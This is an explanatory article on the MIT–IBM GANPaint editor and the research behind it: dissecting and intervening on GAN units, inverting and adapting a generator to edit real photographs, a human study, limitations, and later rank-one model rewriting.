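# Antonio Torralba, GANPaint and "Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior"

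## What is GANPaint, and how were the units behind its brushes found?

GANPaint is an experimental image editor that researchers at MIT and IBM put online in two versions, the first in late 2018 and the second in 2019. Its brushes represent kinds of object instead of colours. A user picks "tree", "door", "dome" or "grass" from a list, chooses whether to draw or erase, and scribbles over part of a picture. An image-generating neural network then changes the picture to match, supplying the outline, colour and texture. In one of the team's examples, a dome replaces a church's steeple and joins smoothly onto the building below. Each brush works by switching a small group of the network's internal parts on or off.

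Switching units on or off does not always do what the user wanted. For example, painting a door onto the sky usually produces no door. This led Antonio Torralba, the MIT professor who oversaw the project, to call GANPaint "a drawing tool with a strong personality" in MIT News' *Teaching artificial intelligence to create visuals with more common sense*.

GANPaint also serves as a research experiment. Nobody labeled trees in the network's training images. If one fixed group of units still makes trees appear and disappear across many images, the network has something like a separate control for trees. Finding such groups required another method, which is older than GANPaint and arguably more important.

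### Two demos and two papers

The first demo, GAN Paint, edits only pictures that the network has generated. Synced's *AI Brush* (2018) reported on 4 December that it had already gone viral on social media. A month later, MIT Technology Review's *A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees* (2019) named Hendrik Strobelt, a research scientist at IBM, as the app's creator. GANPaint Studio followed in 2019 and edits the user's own photographs, provided they show a kind of scene that the network can generate. In Digital Trends' *MIT and IBM’s new A.I. image-editing tool lets you paint with neurons*, Strobelt identified this as what was new about the second tool. The online version still accepted only churches in January 2020, according to PetaPixel's *This App Uses AI to ‘Paint’ New Things Into Your Photos* (2020). A photograph is harder to edit than a generated picture because the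 system must first find internal numbers from which the network can reproduce it.

Each demo has its own paper. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) describe the method behind GAN Paint in *GAN Dissection*, which they presented in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its authors are David Bau, Jun-Yan Zhu, Strobelt, Bolei Zhou, Joshua Tenenbaum, William Freeman and Torralba. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) describe the photo editor in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*. The team first showed the editor in 2019 at SIGGRAPH, a computer-graphics conference. This paper's author list adds William Peebles and Jonas Wulff and omits Tenenbaum and Freeman.

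The findings in both papers are the work of the whole team. Torralba is listed last on each, the usual place in this field for the senior researcher. Bau, the first author of both, was Torralba's doctoral student at the time. From 2017 to 2020, Torralba was also the MIT director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which supported the work, according to MIT News. Torralba has since become faculty head of artificial intelligence and decision-making at MIT, according to MIT News' *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni named 2025 ACM fellows*.

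### Generators, layers and units

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to tell generated images from real photographs. As each network improves, the other's task gets harder, and after long training the generator's images can pass for photographs. The training images have no labels for the objects in them.

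The team used generators that Tero Karras and colleagues had already trained. These were Progressive GANs, a design Karras and colleagues published in 2018, and they were trained on LSUN, a very large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Each scene type has its own generator. The church generator was trained on 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors and the kitchen generator on 2.21 million photographs of kitchens. These figures come from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, a later paper by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) that reworks the method.

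Each of these generators passes 512 random numbers through 15 layers. A layer computes a new grid of numbers from the previous layer's grid, applying the same small formula at every position. The grids grow in stages from 4 × 4 to 256 × 256, the size of the finished image. The last layer outputs the image's red, green and blue values.

A layer holds many numbers at every position of its grid, 512 of them in the early and middle layers. A *unit*, also known as a channel or, more loosely, a neuron, is one of those 512, such as the seventeenth, taken across all positions. The grid of values it takes for a given image is its *feature map*. In layer 4 the grid is 8 × 8, so each unit there has a feature map of 64 values. Training doesn't require those values to mean anything to a person, but some of them seem to. On the project's web page, also titled *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019)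 show unit 365 in layer 4 of the church generator, which is active where trees appear, along with unit 43 for domes, unit 14 for grass and unit 276 for towers.

### Cause or mere correlation?

It would be easy to ask the wrong question here. Write z for the random numbers, r for all the values in one chosen layer, h for the layers up to and including it and f for the layers after it. The image x is then

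x = f(r), where r = h(z).

Since f produces the entire image from r alone, r must contain the information about every tree in the image. Bau and colleagues asked how r contains this information, and specifically whether the trees depend on a small set of units while the rest hardly affect them, or depend a little on all 512 units.

In a network that classifies photographs, a tree unit responds to a tree that is already in the picture. In a generator, as the 2020 paper points out, the unit is active before there is any picture, so it could be helping to draw the tree. But being active wherever trees appear doesn't prove that it does. A unit that contributed only the shade on the ground beneath trees would have a feature map much like a map of the trees, yet the trees would look much the same without it. The team therefore worked in two stages. *Dissection* finds units whose activity matches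 an object, and *intervention* forces units on and off to see whether the object appears and disappears with them.

### Dissection: matching a unit to an object

For a given unit and a concept such as "tree", the team has the generator produce an image and records the unit's feature map. The map is an 8 × 8 grid and the image is 256 × 256 pixels, so the team enlarges the map to the size of the image by interpolation ("upsampling"). They then turn the enlarged map into a mask by marking each pixel as on if the unit's value there exceeds a threshold, and off otherwise. A separate segmentation network, trained on labelled photographs to identify which pixels belong to which object, produces a second mask that marks the trees in the same image.

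The score for how well the two masks agree is *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask).

Suppose the unit's mask has 30 pixels, the tree mask has 40, and 20 pixels lie in both. The union is 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 pixels, and the IoU is 20/50 = 0.4. Identical masks would score 1 and separate ones 0. The team averages the overlap and the union over many generated images before dividing, so activity in images without trees also lowers a unit's score. If a second image has no tree but the unit is active on 10 of its pixels, the average overlap is 10 pixels, the average union is 30, and the score falls to 0.33.

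The result depends on the threshold. For each pairing of a unit with a concept, Bau and colleagues pick the threshold at which the unit's mask is most informative about the object's mask. They do this on a separate set of images by maximising the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy, which is the share of the total uncertainty that the masks have in common. They then label each unit with the concept for which it scores highest. The candidates are the segmentation network's 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials, plus the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, which the team added.

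One unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and it is hard to see what the regions have in common other than being tables. A unit can count as a match with a much lower IoU, anything above 0.05, if its pixel accuracy is also above 0.75. Many units can match the same object. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 units match sofas.

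To check the labels, the team asked crowd workers to name what they saw in the highlighted patches for all 512 units of that living-room layer. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these 201 units. In 104 cases the label was the same word people had used, and a second round of raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. So the labels are usually right, but the method misses almost a quarter of the units that people can name. Some of those units match things for which the segmentation network has no label, such as the white letterbox bars at the top and bottom of a picture. People can also mislabel units. Those who looked at one unit's 20 strongest images labelled it "sofa", but over 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings.

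The procedure comes from earlier work on classifiers, also with Torralba as last author. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) ran a large set of photographs, in which people had already marked 1,197 visual concepts, through networks for recognising scenes and objects, and scored every unit against every concept by IoU. It used a simpler threshold, counting a unit as on wherever its value was among its top 0.5 per cent. A generator takes no photographs as input, so there are no human markings to compare with, and GAN Dissection needs a segmentation network to label the output instead. However, the segmentation network mislabelled parts of an older bedroom generator's distorted pictures as sky, ground and buildings, and the team had to leave out the units associated with the least realistic images before the labels made sense.

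### Intervention: forcing units on and off

Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Torralba, recalls a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin in which a surgeon removes all of a man's "mother" neurons. The man can no longer describe his mother, though he still talks about the red dress she wore. Neuroscientists could only joke about such an experiment, but researchers can run nearly the same one on an image generator, because it produces a new picture each time they remove units.

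The team *ablates* a set of units U at certain positions by setting their values there to zero and running the later layers as usual. It *inserts* them by setting them instead to a constant k, which has one value per unit and is specific to the object. For trees, k is each unit's average value at positions where there are trees, weighted by how much of each position trees cover. Units outside U, and all units at other positions, keep their original values. If trees appear after insertion and disappear after ablation, the units in U cause trees.

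The measure of this is the *average causal effect*, or ACE, a standard quantity in the study of causation:

ACE(U → tree) = average tree presence with U inserted − average tree presence with U ablated.

The segmentation network again identifies the trees, and the team averages the results over many images and positions. Suppose trees cover 30 per cent of the tested positions with U forced on and 5 per cent with U forced off. The ACE is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. For the unit that only makes shade, both figures might be 20 per cent, so its ACE would be zero despite a respectable IoU. The raw difference can never be large for rare objects such as doors, so the team divides it by the share of positions the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 20 per cent, the corrected effect is 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. Door units would also score 1.25 if doors covered 3 per cent of positions with the units forced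 on, 0.5 per cent with them forced off, and 2 per cent normally.

All this presupposes a set U to test. Objects tend to depend on several units together, so testing units one at a time is not enough, and there are roughly 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. Bau and colleagues get around the search by giving each unit a dial α between 0 and 1. At 0 the unit keeps its own value. At 1 it undergoes the full intervention, and at 0.5 it moves halfway to zero in the ablated image and halfway to k in the inserted one. Because the dials move continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together, in small steps, so as to minimise

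−ACE(α) + λ‖α‖,

where ‖α‖ is the overall size of the dial settings and λ sets how heavily that size counts. The first term rewards a strong effect on the object. The second pushes down dials that contribute little, since the aim is a small set.

Dissection also provides the dials' starting values, which are proportional to the units' IoU scores, with the best match at 1. Most positions in a church picture are sky, grass or tree, where nothing will make a door appear, so training on them would give no information about doors. Half of the training positions are therefore places where the object is present, and the other half are places where it is absent but would appear if every unit took its value from k.

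The optimisation may not select the units with the highest IoU. IoU scores each unit alone, by where it is active, while the optimisation scores units by how the image changes when they change together. It can therefore leave out a unit that is merely active where trees appear, and include one whose feature map matches trees poorly but which the later layers rely on. It then keeps the 20 highest dial settings and sets the rest to zero. The team chose 20 as a convention so that it could compare different objects and generators on equal terms. Nothing suggests that exactly 20 units are responsible for trees, and ablating a larger set removes more of them from the image.

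The 2020 paper describes a simpler method for the paint tool itself. Each brush uses the 20 units with the highest IoU for its concept; drawing activates them and erasing sets them to zero. The units are thus chosen by correlation, and each stroke then tests their causal effect. This evidently works well enough, since ablating the 20 best-matching tree units of the church generator removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels.

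### Where in the generator the object units sit

Dissection works on any layer, and the results differ greatly between layers. In the first layer of a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found only two units that leaned towards an object, the ceiling in both cases. Layers 4 to 7 have many units that match objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 onwards, the units match materials, edges and colours. In the 2020 paper's kitchen generator, matches peak at layer 5, where 19 units match whole objects, 41 match parts, six match colours and one matches a material.

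In the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues examined alongside the kitchen generator, object units are most varied in the last convolutional layer, furthest from the pixels. The generator runs in the opposite direction, from abstract numbers to pixels, but its object units appear only after a few layers because the random input is not arranged by object.

A tree brush can't act in the first layer, because no unit there controls trees. In the last few layers, a unit controls something like an edge or a colour, so switching it would be close to ordinary painting. "Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior" therefore makes its edits between layers 4 and 5, on an 8 × 8 grid with 512 units at each position. Each position corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the final image, so a stroke sets the kind of object and roughly where it should go, and the remaining eleven layers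 determine its shape, size and material from the surroundings.

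## How can switching units change a real photograph, and how well did it work?

A photograph taken with a camera has no grid of unit values for a brush to overwrite, so the software must first find a grid from which the generator reproduces the photograph. Researchers call this step *inversion*. It works almost perfectly on the generator's own pictures but poorly on real ones, and much of the method in "Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior" is meant to improve the results on real photographs.

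### Finding the numbers behind a photograph

Bau and colleagues write z for the grid and G for the layers that turn it into an image. (This z is the r of the earlier equations, not the list of random numbers.) They look for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to the photograph x, and measure the distance as

‖x − G(z)‖₁ + λ Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) ‖Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(G(z))‖₁.

The first term adds up the differences in colour, pixel by pixel. The second, the *perceptual loss*, passes both images through VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, and compares the results. Fᵢ is the output of VGG's layer i, Mᵢ is the number of features in that layer, and λ is 10. The second term helps because colour differences alone are a poor measure of how similar two images look. If the generator draws a brick wall perfectly but one pixel too far to the left, many pixels have the wrong colour, though a person would hardly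 notice.

The search starts with an *encoder*, a network that the team trained to predict z directly from the photograph. Gradient descent then adjusts this prediction to reduce the distance. It changes z indirectly, by adjusting the outputs of the three layers before the grid, which keeps z close to the kind of grid that the generator would produce by itself. A free search might match the pixels better, but with unit values that no longer correspond to trees and doors.

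The true z is known for images that the generator made. The recovered values had a correlation of about 99.9 per cent with the true ones, and the redrawn image looked identical to the original. With real photographs, the church generator left out people and vehicles, and the bedroom generator left out some decorations. Zhu (2022), who co-wrote the photo paper, shows a kitchen beside its reconstruction in his lecture slides *Image Editing with Optimization (part II)*. The reconstruction lacks the microwave, lamp, stove, window, table and chairs.

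Either the search or the generator could be at fault. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, blame the generator, because a similar search was more than 99 per cent accurate on generated images. They also compared 10,000 generated images of churches with 10,000 real ones and found that people, cars and fences cover fewer pixels in the generated ones. The generator draws the scene without the missing people rather than smearing or distorting them. Rarity doesn't explain this, since the generator underrepresents people more than fountains, which are less common in the training photographs.

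Even a better generator would lose some detail, because the grid holds 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 numbers and the image holds 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608, six times as many. Gu, Shen and Zhou point out in *Image Processing Using Multi-Code GAN Prior* that if a single short code could reproduce any photograph, it would be an unbeatable way to compress images.

### What a brush stroke does to the grid

Once the software has a grid z, it computes the edited grid zₑ as

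zₑ = (1 − α) ⊙ z + α ⊙ (s·p),

where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The mask α is 1 for the brush's units at the positions the user painted, and 0 for everything else. The first term therefore keeps all values that the stroke doesn't touch. In the second, p holds each unit's average value for the object, and s sets the strength. With s = 0 the formula is the ablation of the earlier experiments, and with s = 1 it is the insertion.

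Suppose a grid had only three units, of which the first and third belong to the tree brush. At one painted position, with invented numbers:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the photograph, z | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Mask, α | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Typical value for trees, p | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Result of drawing, s = 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Result of erasing, s = 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For unit 1, drawing gives (1 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 × 6 = 6. Unit 2 keeps its value of 2 either way. Because the formula replaces values instead of adding to them, a faint tree stroke over an existing tree could weaken the tree. With s = 0.5, for example, unit 3 would drop from 3 to 2.

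The same formula can restyle an object. The team takes p from a reference picture instead of the average over all images. To restyle a dome, for example, they start with a picture whose dome the user likes. They average the positive values of each unit tied to domes in that picture's grid and set all other entries of p to zero. Painting with this p makes the dome in the user's photograph look more like the one in the reference. The team also used the method to give trees spring or autumn leaves.

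### Fitting the generator to one photograph

If the generator renders zₑ, the new dome appears, but the cars in front of the church are gone and the stonework is slightly wrong everywhere. Pasting the dome into the original photograph is one remedy, but its colours and edges may clash with the building. Bau and colleagues instead adjusted the generator until its output matched the photograph outside the brushed area. They call this *image-specific adaptation* and write G′ for the adjusted generator.

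They leave all but the last five layers exactly as they were, because changing the earlier ones might stop the tree units from producing trees. In the late layers, the team multiplies each value by 1 + δ before passing it on. There is a separate δ for every unit at every position, so a δ of 0.1 raises a value of 2 to 2.2 at one spot and leaves the rest of the feature map alone. A small network, R, produces all the δs. It has no input, and its training for each edit starts from random settings. The training minimises

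‖(G′(zₑ) − x) ⊙ (1 − mask)‖₁ + 0.1 Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖².

The mask is 1 under the brush and 0 elsewhere, so the first term, the *match loss*, counts differences from the photograph only outside the stroke. Differences under the stroke don't count because the user wants to replace that part of the photograph. The second term penalises large δs and keeps G′ close to the original generator.

Retraining the weights of the late layers would be more direct, but the team found that it overfits. The retrained layers reproduce the photograph, but every edit changes z, and even small changes in z then cause unrealistic artifacts.

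Adaptation also restores the cars, but only as corrections to fine detail. The grid still has nothing that represents a car, so the user can paint a tree next to a car but has no brush for adding or removing cars.

Training R takes 1,000 steps, or just under 30 seconds on one graphics processor. On unedited photographs, this gives an average *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) of 30.6 decibels, compared with 24.6 after 100 steps. PSNR measures how closely two images agree, and each 10-decibel increase means a tenfold drop in the average squared error. The extra 900 steps therefore cut the squared error to about a quarter, which reduces the typical error from roughly 15 to 7.5 on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255.

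Half a minute is too long to wait after every stroke, so the editor first shows a rough preview. When a user uploads a photograph, the software makes another copy of the generator and retrains its weights once to reproduce the whole unedited picture. That copy renders each stroke almost immediately, but with more artifacts. The user can set the brush size and choose low, medium or high strength. A history panel lists every edit, and the user can delete any of them.

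### The human study

To find out whether adaptation improved the edits enough to justify the time it took, Bau and colleagues asked 206 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge 20 edited images. Each worker saw the original photograph and the unadapted generator's version of the edited region, then chose which of two finished pictures contained the more realistic insertion. One picture came from the full method and the other from one of six alternatives, with 1,200 comparisons for each alternative.

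Four of the alternatives are standard ways to paste part of one picture into another. Colour transfer adjusts the pasted region's overall colours to suit its new surroundings. Poisson blending preserves the changes in brightness and colour inside the region while fitting its border to the photograph. Error-tolerant compositing, a later technique, handles mismatched borders better. Laplacian pyramid blending mixes coarse and fine detail separately. The other two are the generator without adaptation and the copy with retrained weights that provides the preview.

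| Alternative | Share preferring it to the full method |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with retrained weights | 33.1% |

The full method beat every alternative, but its lead over Laplacian blending is too small to be sure of. If people had no preference, the share in 1,200 independent votes would have a standard error of √(0.25/1,200), or 1.44 percentage points. Laplacian blending's share was 2.8 points below 50%, or 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The votes were also not independent, because they covered only 20 images, with an average of 60 votes on each, and one method may suit some images much better than others. If the true preference varied between images with a standard deviation of 15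 points, that variation alone would give a standard error of 15/√20, or 3.4 points. Even Poisson blending's deficit of 5.8 points would then be inconclusive, and only the results for colour transfer and the two other versions of the generator would still be clear.

The workers in the study compared only ways of blending an object into a photograph, because all four pasting methods used the dome or door that the generator had drawn from the same edited grid. Their votes don't show whether the units behind the brush represent the concept "dome", since every picture they saw relied on those units.

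The comparison with the unadapted generator is more informative. Workers had just seen that generator's version of the edit as the example to look for, which the team notes may have raised its score, but it still got only 37.4 per cent. The retrained copy did even worse, which fits the team's warning about overfitting. But that copy differs from the full method in two ways. It changes weights instead of multiplying values, and the team fitted it to the unedited photograph, including the pixels the edit was supposed to replace. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, and later work suggests retraining weights is not always harmful.

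### Later answers to the reconstruction problem

In 2020, Gu and colleagues left the generator unchanged and used several latent codes for one photograph. Each code passes through the early layers. The method then weights the resulting feature maps unit by unit, adds them and sends the sum through the remaining layers. The team tested this on 300 real photographs for each of three Progressive GANs. Compared with using an encoder and optimising a single code, the method raised PSNR from 17.8 to 22.8 for churches and from 18.3 to 25.1 for bedrooms. These scores are below the photo paper's 30.6, although the test images differ and adaptation adjusts far more values. Gu and colleagues could also colourise old pictures and sharpen blurred ones, which they say the photo paper's method can't do because it inverts only part of the generator.

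*Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (Roich, Mokady and colleagues, 2021) went back to retraining weights, this time for faces and with StyleGAN2, a newer generator. The method first finds a code that gives a similar face and responds well to edits. It then holds the code fixed and retrains the generator until that code produces the actual photograph. This takes less than three minutes per picture. An edit that turned the head by 15 degrees before retraining still turned it by 14.9 degrees afterwards, and the edited faces were closer to the original person by a face-recognition network's measure. The generator could still be used for editing after retraining, contrary to what the photo paper's warning would suggest. The warning may still hold for Progressive GANs, or for edits that insert a door in one corner of a scene.

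Later researchers tried to avoid separate training for each photograph. *HyperStyle* (2021) uses a single network, trained on many images, to predict the weight changes for any new image. Work of this kind continues. *MambaStyle* (2025), for example, presents a faster encoder for StyleGAN. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues report in *Image Inversion* (2025) that interest in GAN-based methods has fallen every year as diffusion models, a different kind of image generator, have overtaken them.

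### Where the edits themselves fell short

Better inversion can't add objects that a generator never learned to draw, and each of GANPaint's generators learned only one type of scene. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau and colleagues gave a bedroom generator a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, and it produced an image in which the table looked like a bed with a white sheet. The pictures were also small, and PetaPixel reported that the team described the public demo as "in low resolution and not perfect". Bau and colleagues expected that newer generators could reduce both problems, since their method doesn't depend on a particular generator.

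Changes of appearance were unreliable. Trees took on new looks fairly easily, but domes and skies varied less, and in one case a reference picture changed a dome's shape but not its colour. This may be partly because the method for computing p reduces everything about the reference dome to one average per unit. The team left other ways of copying an appearance to future work.

A more serious failure occurred when a user tried to remove all the chairs from a room. The software set the units that correlate with chairs to zero, and most of each chair disappeared, but distorted pieces resembling chair legs remained. These pieces also appear in the generator's version of the edited room before any adaptation, so poor blending can't be the cause. Bau and colleagues attribute them to *entanglement*, meaning that the internal values that produce one object also affect others, so no simple change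 to them removes only the chairs.

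## What do the edits show about causal concepts inside the network?

Almost all the evidence that units cause objects to appear comes from experiments on images that the generator made itself, reported in GAN Dissection and the 2020 paper on individual units. In "Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior", Bau and colleagues apply these findings, taking both the brush units and the method of switching them from GAN Dissection.

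### Removing objects

When Bau and colleagues switched off the church generator's 20 tree units, just over half of the tree pixels across 10,000 images disappeared, while other objects such as buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the new image showed walls and windows. The team concluded that the generator computes more of a scene than appears in the final image. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Switching off the tree units leaves the layer's other 492 units alone, and the later layers still have to produce a value for every pixel. They could be extending the neighbouring walls across the gap, even if no layer had computed a wall there while the tree was in place.

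Bau and colleagues chose a separate set of 20 units for each of five objects in conference rooms, then switched off one set at a time across 1,000 generated images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms, and in some kinds of scene the generator replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

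The team hypothesizes that this reflects the "level of choice" the generator has learned for each object. A conference room doesn't need curtains, but it would hardly be a conference room without chairs. Likewise, building codes require bedrooms to have windows, so training would rarely reward a bedroom without one.

Another possibility is that 20 units are too few, since many more can match the same object. The kitchen generator also often draws large windows while unit 314, which matches parts of windows, is inactive. Switching off more units would help to decide between the two explanations. Chairs should survive if the generator cannot produce the scene without them, and disappear if they depend on more than the first 20 units. GAN Dissection reports such a test for trees but not for chairs. The chair legs left behind in the photo editor fit either explanation.

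### Repairing faulty images

In the cleanest experiment, on visual faults, Bau and colleagues spent about ten minutes looking at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit in layer 4, and flagged 20 units whose images had obvious distortions. They then generated 10,000 images in which those units were highly active and compared them with 50,000 real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of two sets of images after an image-recognition network has processed them, and a lower score means a closer match.

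Switching off the 20 flagged units improved the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were switched off. Human raters preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random control. The gain applies to images in which the faulty units were strongly active, so the generator's average output would presumably improve less.

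### Inserting doors

Removing certain units shows that objects depend on them. To test whether units can also produce an object, the team forced 20 door units to their typical door values at a single position of the 8 × 8 grid. The same intervention on five buildings produced five different doors, each with a size, direction, material and style that suited the wall. Where there was already a door, the intervention could make it larger. Because the same forced values produced different doors, later layers must combine them with values from the surrounding building.

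The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree. In the later paper, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. This time they set each unit to a level that it normally exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially in place of a window, but were "nearly impossible" to add in trees or sky. GAN Dissection had called this "not possible", while on the project's web page Bau and colleagues say only that such attempts "typically have no effect". The measurements cover only doors, so they don't show that trees or domes are equally hard to misplace.

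To see what happens to the missing door, Bau and colleagues inserted the door units at a sample of positions in layer 4 and measured how much each later layer changed, relative to the usual size of its values. The change at layer 4 was the same at every position. It grew through the following layers and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky.

So the later layers determine whether the door appears. The experiment doesn't identify which units or weights are responsible. The result at layer 14 is almost inevitable, because only one more layer comes before the finished picture. The team said their method couldn't explain why a door can't go in the sky or how the generator suppresses the signal.

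A simple calculation could have this effect. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts twice the sky signal from the door signal, and outputs zero if the result is negative. As an invented example, let the door signal be 6. On a wall, where the sky signal is 0, the unit outputs 6. In the sky, where the sky signal is 4, the result is 6 − 8 = −2, so the unit outputs zero and no door appears.

### Is it common sense?

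The team and others described the missing door in much grander terms in public. Torralba spoke of the tool's "strong personality" and told MIT News in 2019 that it "might decide not to draw anything" if a user asked for an object in an impossible place. Jaakko Lehtinen of Aalto University saw in GANs something "beginning to look a bit like common sense". Lehtinen took no part in the project but had helped design the Progressive GAN it studied. Bau had already told MIT Technology Review that "certain aspects of common sense" were emerging.

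Bau compared machine-learning systems to black boxes, and to old televisions that people fix by hitting them on the side, and argued that there was meaningful information inside them. The artifact experiment supports this well, since the team found faulty parts inside the generator and switched them off. Zhu said that understanding GANs might make fake images easier to detect, but the experiments don't test this.

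"Common sense" is harder to justify. The interventions show that certain units control whether trees and doors appear, but a generator could have such controls without anything else that people know about trees, such as that they grow and can burn. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a 2023 chapter, sets a more modest standard, under which a unit must be active where the concept is present and also function as that concept in the network's processing. The chapter strongly criticises the earlier Network Dissection, in which an overlap of only 4 per cent could count as a match, but calls GAN Dissection "a strong step in the right direction" because it manipulates the units. The door units seem to meet this standard, at least as a group. They are also evidence against the idea that the generator merely replays memorised pictures, since one intervention produces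 many different doors.

The missing door could simply reflect the training photographs. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) found that GANs reproduce biases in their training data, such as a tendency to centre objects, though they could push the images somewhat beyond these biases. An arrangement can be rare or absent in photographs because photographers usually centre the subject, or because it is physically impossible, like a floating door. Bau and colleagues found that the church generator also draws too few people and cars, although both can appear in front of a church. An object's absence from the output therefore doesn't show that the generator distinguishes the impossible from the unusual.

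Still, the network does apply the rule it learned from statistics, and it seems to do so even when someone interferes with the units. The experiments don't test whether the rule extends sensibly to unfamiliar scenes, which it would have to do to count as "common sense".

Intervening on a network may produce misleading results. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that swapping individual values between a network's internal states can create states that never occur naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In other cases it activates pathways that are normally inactive, and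 the result can falsely appear to confirm the researchers' hypothesis.

A door stroke in the sky looks like a good example of the problem Grant and colleagues describe, though they didn't study GANPaint. Twenty units take values typical of doors while the other 492 keep values typical of sky. Ordinary generation probably never produces that combination, so the missing door might be an accidental response to an unnatural input. The objection is weaker against the other results. Zeroing the artifact units made images more realistic, and the doors on buildings matched their walls. Both results would be surprising if forcing the units had seriously disrupted the later layers.

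The scoring also has a problem. A segmentation network counts the doors and trees, and its average IoU on objects is only 23.4 per cent, according to Bau and colleagues. It learned from real photographs, in which doors are in walls, so it might fail to recognise a door in the sky even if the generator drew one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the tracing experiment measured the generator's own layers and found weaker effects near sky and trees. The artifact test doesn't depend on the segmentation network either.

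### Rewriting the rules

The missing door led to another project. Bau told MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art* that the missing door was "like an 'if' statement in a program", and he spent several sleepless nights looking for the equivalent in the generator's layers. The project produced a way to edit the generator's weights, which affects every picture the generator will produce, whereas GANPaint changes one picture at a time.

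Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat a layer as a memory that stores pairs of *keys* and *values*. A key k is the list of all the unit values at one position coming into the layer. The value v is the pattern that the layer produces in response. Leaving aside some further steps, the layer multiplies the key by its matrix of weights, W:

v = Wk.

Similar places in different images have similar keys. If the key for the top of a tower retrieves a pattern that draws a tower top, replacing that pattern with one for a treetop should make trees grow from towers throughout the generator's output. The difficulty is to do this without changing everything else. Write k\* for the tower key, v\* for the treetop pattern and W₀ for the original weights. The new weights W₁ must satisfy W₁k\* = v\* while keeping the squared error over all the stored pairs as small as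 possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − W₀k\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the stored keys, so C records which unit values tend to occur together. The added term is a *rank-one* matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of one list of numbers, C⁻¹k\*, which is the direction of the edit. Λ sets how far each row of the weights moves in that direction.

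A layer with two input units shows why C matters. Suppose walls have the key (1, 0) and tower tops have the key (1, 1), with nine walls for every tower top. Then C has rows (10, 1) and (1, 1), and C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1). The edit acts only through the second unit, which is off for walls, so it changes tower tops without changing walls. An edit along the key (1, 1) would change walls half as much as tower tops.

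Real layers include non-linear steps, so the team keeps the direction and finds Λ by gradient descent. The user copies a treetop from one generated picture, pastes it onto a tower in another, and marks a few more towers to show where the rule should apply. An edit takes about eight seconds.

The team tested similar edits on 10,000 images from a StyleGAN2 church generator, replacing domes with spires or trees. The table gives the share of dome pixels that changed as intended. Unwanted change measures visible differences outside the domes, where 0 means none.

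| What the edit could change | Dome to spire | Unwanted change | Dome to tree | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, restricted direction | 92.03% | 0.02 | 48.65% | 0.03 |
| One layer, any direction | 80.69% | 0.29 | 41.32% | 0.45 |
| All weights | 41.16% | 0.36 | 10.16% | 0.31 |

Restricting the direction made the edits more effective and more precise. A rank-one edit also removed unwanted text better than zeroing units did. Among 1,000 images from the same generator, 64 had watermark-like text in the middle and 26 had text at the bottom. Zeroing 30 text units removed all the middle text but left six cases at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four cases and began to distort the rest of the picture. The rank-one edit removed the text in every case.

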